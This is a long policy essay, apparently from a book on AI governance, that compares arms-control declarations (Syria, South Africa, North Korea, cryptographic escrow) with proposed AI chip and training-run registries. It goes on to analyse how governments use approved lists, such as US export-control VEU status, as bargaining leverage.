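The two parties to New START had been counting each other's missiles since the 1970s. Syria, by contrast, had never admitted to having a full chemical arsenal when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites to the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

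Inspectors reached almost all of Syria's declared chemical weapons sites within weeks, despite the civil war, and by June 2014 ships had taken the last of the declared chemicals abroad for destruction.

A separate OPCW team began looking for gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014, using interviews, documents and chemical samples. Syria then declared a plant for making the poison ricin and several research laboratories, and it amended its declaration more than a dozen times. By late 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and settled seven. Some of the other 19 concerned possible large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions.

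An amendment can be an honest correction, and states will submit fewer of them if inspectors treat every one as an admission of cheating. Syria's amendments are hard to see as honest corrections, because they tended to follow evidence that inspectors had already found. In April 2017, almost three years after Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but the government denied it.

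After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors back in. The OPCW said there might be more than 100 other locations to examine. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Assad declared, but they learned very little from this about what he had kept.

### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material that autumn, but President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, then had to determine whether South Africa was still hiding enough material for another bomb.

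To check whether the country had hidden any uranium, inspectors worked out how much it could ever have produced, because counting what was in the stores would miss anything kept elsewhere. They went through the daily operating records of its enrichment plant, which had closed in 1990, and compared what had gone in with what had come out.

The method relies on the fact that enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, the isotope that powers a bomb. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. It declares 300 kilograms of product at 90 percent purity, which contains 270 kilograms. The other 441 kilograms should be in the 99.7 tonnes of waste, at a concentration of 0.44 percent. If inspectors sample the waste and find only 0.40 percent, about 42 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing.

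That would be most of the material for one of South Africa's bombs, each of which held roughly 55 kilograms of enriched uranium. It could also be a small error in measuring a very large heap of waste. The IAEA found an apparent discrepancy in South Africa's figures and spent months reviewing it with the plant's staff. It concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made, and it found no sign of a missing stock.

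This kind of evidence can support no conclusion stronger than "consistent with." South Africa is still the best of these cases, largely because of what its government did. It had destroyed many documents about the design of the bombs, but it kept the production records and let inspectors visit sites it hadn't declared. A country that wanted to keep a bomb could have falsified or destroyed the production records.

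### North Korea's plutonium figure

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the episode as a success for monitoring and a model for AI, but detecting the discrepancy did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

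North Korea made another declaration in 2008, during talks with the United States, China and three other countries. In May it gave American diplomats more than 18,000 pages of operating records from its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon. On 26 June it delivered a declaration of about 60 pages to China, which chaired the talks. The declaration reportedly gave a total of a little under 40 kilograms of plutonium.

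President George W. Bush responded the same day by lifting some sanctions and starting to remove North Korea from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The next day, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

The parties had not yet agreed how to check the figure. The United States wanted inspectors to take samples of the reactor's graphite and waste, from which they could have estimated how much plutonium it had made. When Washington delayed removing North Korea from its terrorism list, North Korea began to reverse the disabling of its Yongbyon facilities. The United States took it off the list in October, after what American officials described as a verbal understanding on verification. North Korea then denied having agreed to sampling. The talks ended in December without a written verification plan and never resumed. North Korea tested a second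 bomb in May 2009.

The declaration also omitted uranium enrichment, although American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages of the records. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges. Perfect sampling at Yongbyon might have confirmed the declared amount of plutonium without revealing that plant.

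### When a list is also a map of targets

Even a government that intends to disarm has a good reason to hold back a full list of its weapons and sites. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) describe an American plan that called for North Korea to declare the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons, and to describe every site that had made, tested or stored them. They put the number of sites at 100 to 200. If North Korea had handed over such a list and the talks had then collapsed, the United States could have used it to choose bombing targets.

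The Americans also worried, reasonably, that if North Korea disclosed one site at a time, it could learn which sites the United States already knew about and adjust the rest of its list to match.

Philippe and colleagues propose a cryptographic escrow to deal with both fears. North Korea would write the whole declaration at the start and publish a short code calculated from it with a hash function. It would later reveal the entries one by one, and anyone could check each against the code. A hash function also let Ines Marlow, the fictional penetration tester, prove one fact about herself without revealing the others.

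### A sealed list with four entries

Suppose a state has four sites to declare. It adds a random number to each entry, as the issuer of Marlow's credential did, and runs the result through the hash function to get a code. The example uses four-character codes, but real ones would have 64 or more characters.

| Entry | Contents | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor, no warheads | 7c1e |
| 2 | Missile base, 12 missiles | 0b95 |
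| 3 | Storage site, 8 warheads | d43a |
| 4 | Enrichment plant, 2,000 centrifuges | 61f8 |

The state then joins the codes for entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, which gives a27d. It does the same with entries 3 and 4 and gets 3e60. Finally it joins a27d and 3e60 and hashes them to produce f519. It publishes f519 and keeps everything else secret.

Six months later the two sides agree on an inspection of the storage site. The state hands over the text of entry 3 with its random number, the code 61f8 for entry 4, and the code a27d for the first pair. (The caption to the paper's four-site diagram leaves out the code for the other pair, but the check can't work without it.) The inspectors hash entry 3 to get d43a, hash d43a with 61f8 to get 3e60, and hash a27d with 3e60 to get f519. This matches the published code, and the inspectors have learned nothing about the reactor, the missile base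 or the enrichment plant.

If the state had since moved three warheads out and changed the entry to five, the entry's code would no longer have been d43a, and the final result wouldn't have matched f519. The match therefore proves that the state wrote this entry before it published f519 and hasn't changed it since.

It doesn't prove that the entry was true or that the list was complete. The state could have had 11 warheads on the first day and written 8, or it could have left a fifth site off the list. Only inspectors who open the doors can check the number of warheads, and they would need some other reason to look for a fifth site.

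Philippe and colleagues propose a way to deal with sites that a state leaves out of its declaration. They lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over North Korea and give each point its own entry. Most of the entries would be sealed statements that nothing is there. If American intelligence suspected a certain valley, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that entry. To hide a site, North Korea would therefore have to make a specific false statement about a known place on a known date.

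Whenever North Korea denied having a site at the coordinates, a special inspection would follow. This step is the weak point, because North Korea refused a request for such an inspection in 1993. Each question would also reveal to North Korea what the Americans suspected, and each confirmed site would give the Americans another target. With enough questions, the Americans could reconstruct the whole map, so the two sides would have to agree on a limit on the number of questions.

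The sealed declaration covers only a single moment, so the proposal also requires North Korea to freeze production and stop moving weapons between sites. A later paper, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), tries to account for movement by combining sealed declarations with zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a change to a warhead's record obeys the treaty without revealing the record.

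An escrow probably wouldn't have saved the 2008 talks, because they broke down over whether inspectors could take samples, and sealing a list, by whatever method, can't replace sampling.

### What states would declare about AI

No treaty requires states to declare their AI systems or the chips that run them. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone and wants governments to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of an agreement that would be led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

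The proposed register resembles New START's but would list chips instead of missiles. It would cover any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | New START | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | Missiles, launchers and heavy bombers | Groups of more than 16 H100s or equivalent |
| Particulars | Type, location and identifier | Location, type, quantity, connections and any serial numbers |
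| Regular updates | Every six months | Every 90 days |
| Notice of movement | 48 hours for new missiles leaving Votkinsk | 14 days for any transfer of chips, with approval |
| Who checks | The other party | An international technical body, plus the parties |

States would have 120 days to find these chips, move them into declared buildings and submit the first register. A broken chip would stay on the list until somebody certified its destruction, so that a state could not hide a working chip by reporting it broken.

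States would also declare training runs. The draft would ban any run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of New York's threshold. Before a run of more than 10^22, the state would have to report the code, the data and the expected number of operations, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. This goes far beyond anything in New START. A Chinese inspector who read an American company's training code might learn how to build a better model, a risk that didn't arise when Russian inspectors counted the warheads on American missiles.

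Companies will probably resist inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. I think this is a more realistic starting point than broader inspections, though inspectors would learn much less about what a company was training.

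Other proposals place the declarations elsewhere in the supply chain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) envisages an international body that monitors chip factories and keeps a database of all powerful AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, adapts the IAEA's practice of checking the design of nuclear plants. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its plans to make sure it had no hidden rooms full of chips. Scher and colleagues cite *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, among other works, for monitoring what declared chips are doing.

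The fear that declarations could serve as a target list applies to AI as well. Scher and colleagues say openly that they want chips in fewer, declared places partly because other states could then disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. Declaring the largest data centres adds little danger, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. But a government might be much more reluctant to reveal a small military cluster.

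### Why a model is harder to declare than a warhead

Scher and colleagues ask states to list chips and training runs rather than copies of a model. Somebody can check a declaration of eight warheads in a bunker by counting them, but a declared number of model copies could be out of date within a minute, because an engineer can make another with one command and carry it out of the building on a disk.

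Most of this does not cover models that already exist. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. No government could recall the published models. The draft would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, so people could keep a powerful model but couldn't legally improve it by much.

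Inspectors could try to check computing as the IAEA checked South African uranium, by calculating how many operations a data centre could have performed and comparing the total with the declared work. For example, 100,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier, used at 40 percent of capacity, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The operator's declared work, from training to answering customers' questions, should add up to that total.

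But actual chip use might have been 44 percent. The difference would be 3.1 × 10^25 operations, enough for about 30 training runs at the draft's limit. South Africa's uranium figures were uncertain by perhaps one bomb's worth of material, and even that was serious. A balance sheet for computing would need to be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point of chip use to rule out even one forbidden run in a data centre of this size, so inspectors would also have to examine what the chips were doing.

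*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes escrow, a sealed list of records, among its cryptographic tools. A company could publish one code each month for the logs of all its training runs, then open a single log when inspectors asked about it. The inspectors would know that the log was written before they asked, but not whether it accurately described what the chips had done.

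Small sites are a further problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group just under the limit poses little threat alone. Twenty such groups could get there in about five weeks if they worked together efficiently. The draft forbids linking them, but none would be on the register. Baker and colleagues note that progress in spreading training over many small sites makes inspections for hidden clusters less useful. They think whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip would be less affected.

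When a company rents computing power abroad, it can be unclear which state should declare its training run. This problem doesn't arise for an American missile in North Dakota, which belongs to the United States and appears on the American list. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips in Malaysia that belong to a Singaporean firm, the draft clearly requires Malaysia to list the chips. It is less clear which state must report the training run, because each must report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Malaysia could argue that the company is headquartered in China, and China could argue that the chips are in Malaysia. A real treaty would need to require both to report the run, because reporting it twice would do less harm than not reporting it at all.

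Declarations about AI chips can also go out of date faster than declarations about missiles. Converting a declared missile to another use requires a factory, but the owner of a data centre can switch its chips from answering customers' queries to training a new model within hours. A day after an accurate declaration, the register might still list the right number of chips in the right building, even though they are now being used for a forbidden purpose.

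### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China started an official dialogue on AI in September 2026. Their teams discussed AI alongside trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that month, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They didn't specify which incidents would count or what information they would exchange, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

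On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the countries to use the next round to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries can exchange testing methods without disclosing the names and sizes of the models they test.

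Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control, without mentioning military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

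None of these accounts mentions an exchange of lists of models, chips, data centres or developers. Officials may have raised the idea in private, and the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. But such an exchange would be surprising, because the two governments haven't published a definition of an incident. The United States had also tightened its limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, which China opposed. A Chinese list of data centres would help American officials enforce those limits.

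The incident channel could still lead to some domestic record-keeping. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports from 1 January 2027, but they will go to a state office that has no part in the talks with China.

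Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even modest agreements between the two countries seem to move slowly. Their armed forces, for example, were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had announced after Xi's visit in September, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

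## Whether a registry gives bargaining power

Bargaining power is the ability to change what another party agrees to by changing the consequences of refusing. A registry gives this power only to someone who can use it to grant, withhold or discover something another party cares about. An official who decides which AI developers may sell their models can demand much more from them than one who only has a mailing list.

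People can use a registry as leverage in five ways.

| Use of the registry | Who gains | What makes it effective | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to admit someone | The government or developer that controls the list | The applicant has no good substitute | A rival product or an open model |
| Threatening to remove someone | The same government or developer | The user depends on access, and others have lost it before | Carrying out the threat, or users who prepare for it |
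| Demanding a list and treating refusal as an admission | The regulator, supplier or rival state that asks | The asker knows the information exists and can punish lies | Innocent reasons to stay silent |
| Trading one list for another | Both states, if the lists are worth about the same | Either side can stop sending updates | Information already sent, which nobody can take back |
| Organising the people on a list | The developers or users named, or an official who wants them to act together | Enough of them take part | Members who leave the effort to others |

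Removing a customer usually hurts it more than refusing it at the start. A hospital that loses GPT-6 Cyber after a year may have already cancelled its old security tools and retrained its staff, while one that OpenAI turned down would still be using whatever tools it had. But after removing a hospital, OpenAI has little left to threaten it with, and other customers may start keeping a second supplier.

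### The cost of staying off a register

A developer can compare the cost of registering with the risk of hiding. Let c be the cost of disclosing what the registry asks for, p the chance that officials catch a developer that stays off it, F the fine, and V the business the developer would then lose. The developer registers if:

c < p(F + V)

Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $2 million, mainly because rivals would learn who its investors are, and officials have an even chance of catching it if it doesn't register. New York's daily penalty comes to $365,000 over a year, which makes the expected fine $182,500, so the developer stays off the register. Better detection wouldn't change that decision, because even a certain fine of $365,000 is less than $2 million.

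If the developer would also lose a $30 million contract when caught, the expected cost of hiding rises to 0.5 × $30.365 million, or about $15.2 million, and the developer registers. It would register even if officials had only a 7 percent chance of catching it.

The model leaves out that a developer caught hiding will probably have to register anyway, and so pay the $2 million as well as the fine. Adding this cost isn't enough by itself to make the fine deter hiding, since half of $2.365 million is only about $1.2 million, less than the cost of registering.

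Most of the registrar's leverage in this example comes from the developer's customers. Doubling the fine would add $182,500 to the expected cost of hiding, while a second $30 million customer that insisted on proof of registration would add $15 million. A developer that uses its model only to trade shares has no such customers. To make that developer register, the state would need a fine above $4 million or a court order that stopped it from trading.

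### When silence counts as an admission

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument about sellers who can prove how good their products are. If buyers treat silence as a bad sign, the sellers with the best products will offer proof. Buyers then think less of the sellers who are still silent, so the next-best sellers offer proof too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from doing so.

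The same reasoning applies to a chip supplier that asks five data centres how many chips they rent to Chinese companies. The true answers are 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, and the supplier prefers to sell to those with low numbers. At first it assumes the average, 500, for any data centre that doesn't answer. The one that rents none will prove it. The average for the other four is 625, so those with 250 and 500 would rather give their real figures. That leaves two data centres with an average of 875, and the one with 750 answers as well. The supplier can then work out that the silent one has 1,000.

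The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips puts a version of this argument into law. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. Under that reading, if a data centre has an innocent reason for silence, the supplier might resolve the red flag with other evidence, such as public ownership records. On either reading, the data centre may get no chips until someone answers the supplier's questions about its customers.

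For this to work, the supplier must know that the information exists. A data centre bills its large customers, so it can't plausibly claim not to know who they are. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had no record of its users' nationalities, so its failure to produce one didn't indicate how many foreigners were using its models.

There must also be a penalty for lying. If nobody checked the answers, the data centre with 1,000 Chinese-rented chips would report none, as would the three with smaller numbers, and the supplier couldn't tell which of the five identical answers were true.

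The argument also weakens when honest parties have other reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a supplier asks 100 data centres to name their customers. Ten refuse because they serve restricted customers, and another 30 refuse because privacy laws or contracts forbid them to name anyone, so only a quarter of those that refuse are hiding restricted customers. The supplier could reduce innocent refusals by asking only whether each data centre has a restricted customer above the legal threshold.

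Even correctly inferring from a party's silence that it is hiding something may not change anything. Other governments suspected North Korea after it refused inspections in 1993, but their suspicion didn't stop it from building a bomb. A chip supplier has more bargaining power because it can withhold chips.

### The validated end-user list

Since 2007 the United States has kept a list of companies approved to receive exports of controlled technology. A company with this validated end-user (VEU) status can receive specified goods at a named site in China or India without its supplier needing a licence for each sale.

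Under the BIS rules, officials consider factors including a company's history of appropriate use, its compliance with export controls, its ties to other companies and its willingness to accept inspections. Goods sent to China under the programme must have civilian uses. A company that fails to get the status can still receive goods under ordinary licences, so refusing admission makes its access slower and less certain but does not cut it off entirely.

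Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes other agencies, decide who gets the status. Their procedures, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, require a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one. Removal is therefore a serious threat, because if only the four departments vote, three can remove a company and any one of the four can then block its return.

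The status became valuable in October 2022, when the United States sharply restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, where the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix had large plants. BIS gave the companies a waiver, then extended it in 2023 through the VEU programme. BIS had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

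BIS had already shown that it would remove members. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) explains that in December 2024 BIS took three companies off the list while adding 140 others to the Entity List, an export blacklist. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced the removal of Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants, including one in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* reports that a Taiwanese-owned plant also lost its status.

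The removals took effect on 31 December. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that removing the Korean-owned plants would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. These would take 495 hours, or just under half an hour each, which is trivial for companies of this size. The estimate didn't include the risk that the plants could lose supplies if officials didn't approve the applications.

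In practice, Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix less burdensome annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, also received one for its Nanjing plant and said its suppliers would not need individual licences, according to SoylentNews.

An annual licence gives the government more leverage than VEU status, even if it covers the same equipment, because the company has to apply again every year and loses the licence if officials do nothing. A company with VEU status kept it until officials voted to remove it.

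### What Washington got in return

BIS gave competition as a reason for removing the plants' VEU status. No American-owned plant in China had that status, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) argues that the change put the foreign companies "on par with their competitors". In the announcement, BIS did not ask Samsung or SK Hynix for anything in exchange. It said it intended to license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.

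A year later, SK Hynix was discussing a plan for its American subsidiary, Solidigm, to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York. They would make NAND memory, which data centres use for storage. The company also wanted licences to put more American equipment into its Dalian plant, and argued that the extra revenue would help pay for the New York plants. These details come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

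The offer of $45 billion came after Washington took away a privilege, but the evidence does not show that one caused the other. Demand for memory was rising quickly, which was reason enough to build new plants, and a federal tax credit due to expire at the end of the year could explain the hurry. Solidigm said it was considering sites around the world and had not decided on any. No published account shows that officials demanded an American plant in exchange for a licence.

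According to accounts of the talks, SK Hynix itself linked the two projects. Its executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, and Lutnick had seemed excited about the New York plants. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still opposed more equipment for expansion or upgrades in China. By early November, SK Hynix had neither received a new licence for Dalian nor made a firm commitment to build in New York.

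They also disagreed about what counted as expansion. SK Hynix had built the empty cleanroom in Dalian in 2023 and argued that filling it would not add capacity, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). This argument is weak if the new equipment would let the plant make more chips. But Commerce could have avoided some of the dispute by defining capacity when it announced its policy.

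Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it needs. Washington therefore has limited leverage over SK Hynix. If Commerce let the Dalian plant fall behind, it might also reduce the money available for New York.

The removals don't seem to have pushed either Korean company out of China. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*, a senior SK Hynix executive says China's share of the company's production is largely unchanged and the company has no plans to scale back. The article also reports that Samsung's investment in its Xi'an plant rose 68 percent in 2025 and SK Hynix's investment in Dalian rose 52 percent. Those figures are weak evidence of how the companies responded to losing VEU status, because both had it until the last day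 of that year.

Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants by October 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Samsung said it was doing so in close cooperation with Washington. This is hard to reconcile with the policy of refusing licences for upgrades, unless Washington and the companies define an upgrade differently or the companies used equipment that needed no licence.

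Washington clearly gained quantity limits and a yearly chance to say no. It could impose these without persuading anyone, so they show its legal power more than any success at bargaining. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a better example of an exchange, because Lutnick's letter made lifting the controls conditional on three commitments from the company.

### Chips in exchange for approved status

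In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use an approved list on a much larger scale. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Companies that met security and other conditions could have gained approved status and built data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment.

The rule built on an October 2024 programme that had extended VEU status to data centres, with what BIS (2024) called "detailed and verifiable criteria". Under the new version, a company from the United States or certain allied countries could seek a single approval to build almost anywhere, while companies from most other countries could seek approval for specified locations. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would normally refuse further licences, but chips for a data centre with location-specific approval didn't count towards that quota.

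Under BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), an American company with the broader approval had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States, and at least 75 percent in the United States and certain allied countries combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company with a million chips could therefore place at most 250,000 outside the United States and those allies, and it would need at least four countries to do so, since each could receive no more than 70,000.

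These conditions could have changed where companies built data centres, but the government never enforced them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". If a company or country made a concession during those four months, the timing alone wouldn't prove that the rule caused it.

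The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its VEU programme for data centres, but it kept the idea of approved parties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception to the new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, limited to transactions among certain preapproved entities. The rule also treats chips differently depending on whether their designer is "approved" or "authorized". Companies headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

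In part of the rule, the US government waives a licence requirement in exchange for a regular record of where advanced chips went. Suppliers now need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if they are reported. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the supplier or whoever transfers the chips must make the reports, which Katten describes as monthly.

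Foreign companies may still doubt how long the new rule will last. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue it. Commerce has said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or adding entities to its blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA. But a government that saw Washington abandon the Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect might reasonably wait before making expensive changes.

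### Trading one list for another

Two states can both gain by exchanging lists of their AI data centres, but neither wants to go first. Suppose each would pay $10 million to see the other's list and thinks revealing its own would cost it $6 million. If both send their lists, each is $4 million better off. If only one does, it loses $6 million and the other gains $10 million.

The two sides can reduce the risk by sending the lists in ten equal parts. The first sender then risks only $600,000. If the other side kept the first part and sent nothing, it would gain $1 million instead of the $4 million it could get by completing the exchange. The last part is a problem because whoever sends second can save $600,000 by withholding it. Regular updates with no fixed end date help because each side still has something to lose by cheating.

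Losing American data did not bring Russia back to the New START exchanges. A country that already has good satellites and years of past declarations may lose little when it stops receiving new ones.

Lists of AI chips go out of date faster than lists of missiles, so each side would have more reason to keep exchanging updates. But the United States and China may not value each other's lists equally. American officials could use a Chinese list to enforce export controls, while China can already learn about many large American data centres from building permits and company announcements. China might want something else in return, such as an easing of those controls.

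### Organising the people on a list

The people on a list can also use it. Before a union election in the United States, the employer must give the union a list of eligible workers with their contact details. Without it, organisers might never reach some workers, such as those on the night shift.

A published register of AI developers could work in a similar way. The companies on New York's list share the cost of the office that regulates them, so they have a common reason to question its budget. Smaller ones could also hire a lawyer together. Officials can use the same list to call every large developer to a meeting after a serious incident and to check which ones are absent.

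Users would gain more, because an individual customer often has little power. A hospital can't easily persuade OpenAI to give up its right to suspend customers without a refund. If 200 approved organisations asked for an independent review of suspensions, OpenAI would have to consider what it would lose if they all left. But first they would have to find one another. The organisations the government approved for Mythos 5 can't use the official list to do this, because the government hasn't published it.

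Such a group would probably be fragile. Each hospital would benefit from better terms whether or not it had joined the campaign, so many would leave the work to others. Competing companies must also avoid breaking competition law, especially if they jointly threaten to stop buying. Excluded users would find it even harder to organize, since they are rarely on any list.

### How pressure drives developers off a register

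Using a registry for leverage can discourage developers from registering. In the registration model, the developer with a $30 million contract registers because disclosure costs $2 million and hiding costs about $15.2 million. Suppose it comes to believe that officials will use the registry to choose targets for pressure, and sees a 20 percent chance of an order that would cost it $100 million. The expected cost of registering rises to $22 million, so the developer hides instead.

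This would make the register less complete. It could also make it less accurate, because a developer that registers has more reason to understate its training compute or disguise its owners. The government might win a concession from one registrant while several developers it most needs to know about stay off the register.

This objection doesn't apply to large companies, because a developer with thousands of business customers and a famous product can't hide, whatever officials do with the register. Pressure will mostly drive away developers that are small, private or willing to work abroad. A register that contained only famous companies would look complete to the public but omit the developers that officials know least about.

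Excluded parties can also find substitutes. China has told its chipmakers to use domestic tools for half of their new capacity, according to SoylentNews. Chinese toolmakers are still years behind the leading Western ones, so American equipment still gives the United States strong leverage. Export controls didn't create China's wish for its own chip industry, but each time a factory manages without an American machine, the next refusal to sell would hurt it less. Users of AI models could switch much faster if an open model did the same job.

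Favouritism is difficult to prove or disprove when officials keep their criteria secret. Suppose 40 companies apply for a restricted model and officials approve 20. Fifteen of those approved have recently announced investments in the United States, compared with five of those turned down. Officials may have rewarded the investors, or large companies may be more likely both to invest and to have good security departments. If the government published its security standards and each company's result, outsiders could compare approval rates for investors and other companies that met the same standard.

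### Safeguards against coercive use

Published criteria reduce the room for favouritism, but they have to be specific. The VEU rules are public, yet they let officials consider a company's relationships with other companies without explaining which relationships are acceptable. A rule that every user must have a physical security key is much easier to apply evenly. Officials can reasonably keep some fraud checks secret, since criminals would otherwise learn to avoid them, but they should still publish the basic entry conditions.

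Appeals help when someone has made an ordinary mistake, such as confusing two companies with similar names. The VEU procedures let a dissatisfied agency take a decision to a higher committee, but they don't mention a similar route for the company. A company can ask to be removed from the Entity List, but according to CustomsMobile, it can't appeal a refusal through the bureau's normal process. A better system would send the case to people who did not make the original decision and give them a deadline. The VEU committee has 30 days to decide on an application, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

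Judicial approval gives stronger protection against political pressure. A law could require officials to get a judge's approval before they remove a company from the register or use the register against it. In an emergency, they could act first and seek approval within a week. The US Supreme Court protected the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group, in 1958. It ruled that Alabama could not force the group to hand over the list, because members had lost their jobs and faced threats after their names became public.

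Judges are less likely to overrule officials on export controls, where much of the evidence may be classified. Congress has also exempted these controls from some of the usual procedures, which is why BIS could remove the Korean-owned plants without first inviting public comment. Court review would at least make officials put their reasons in writing for someone outside the department.

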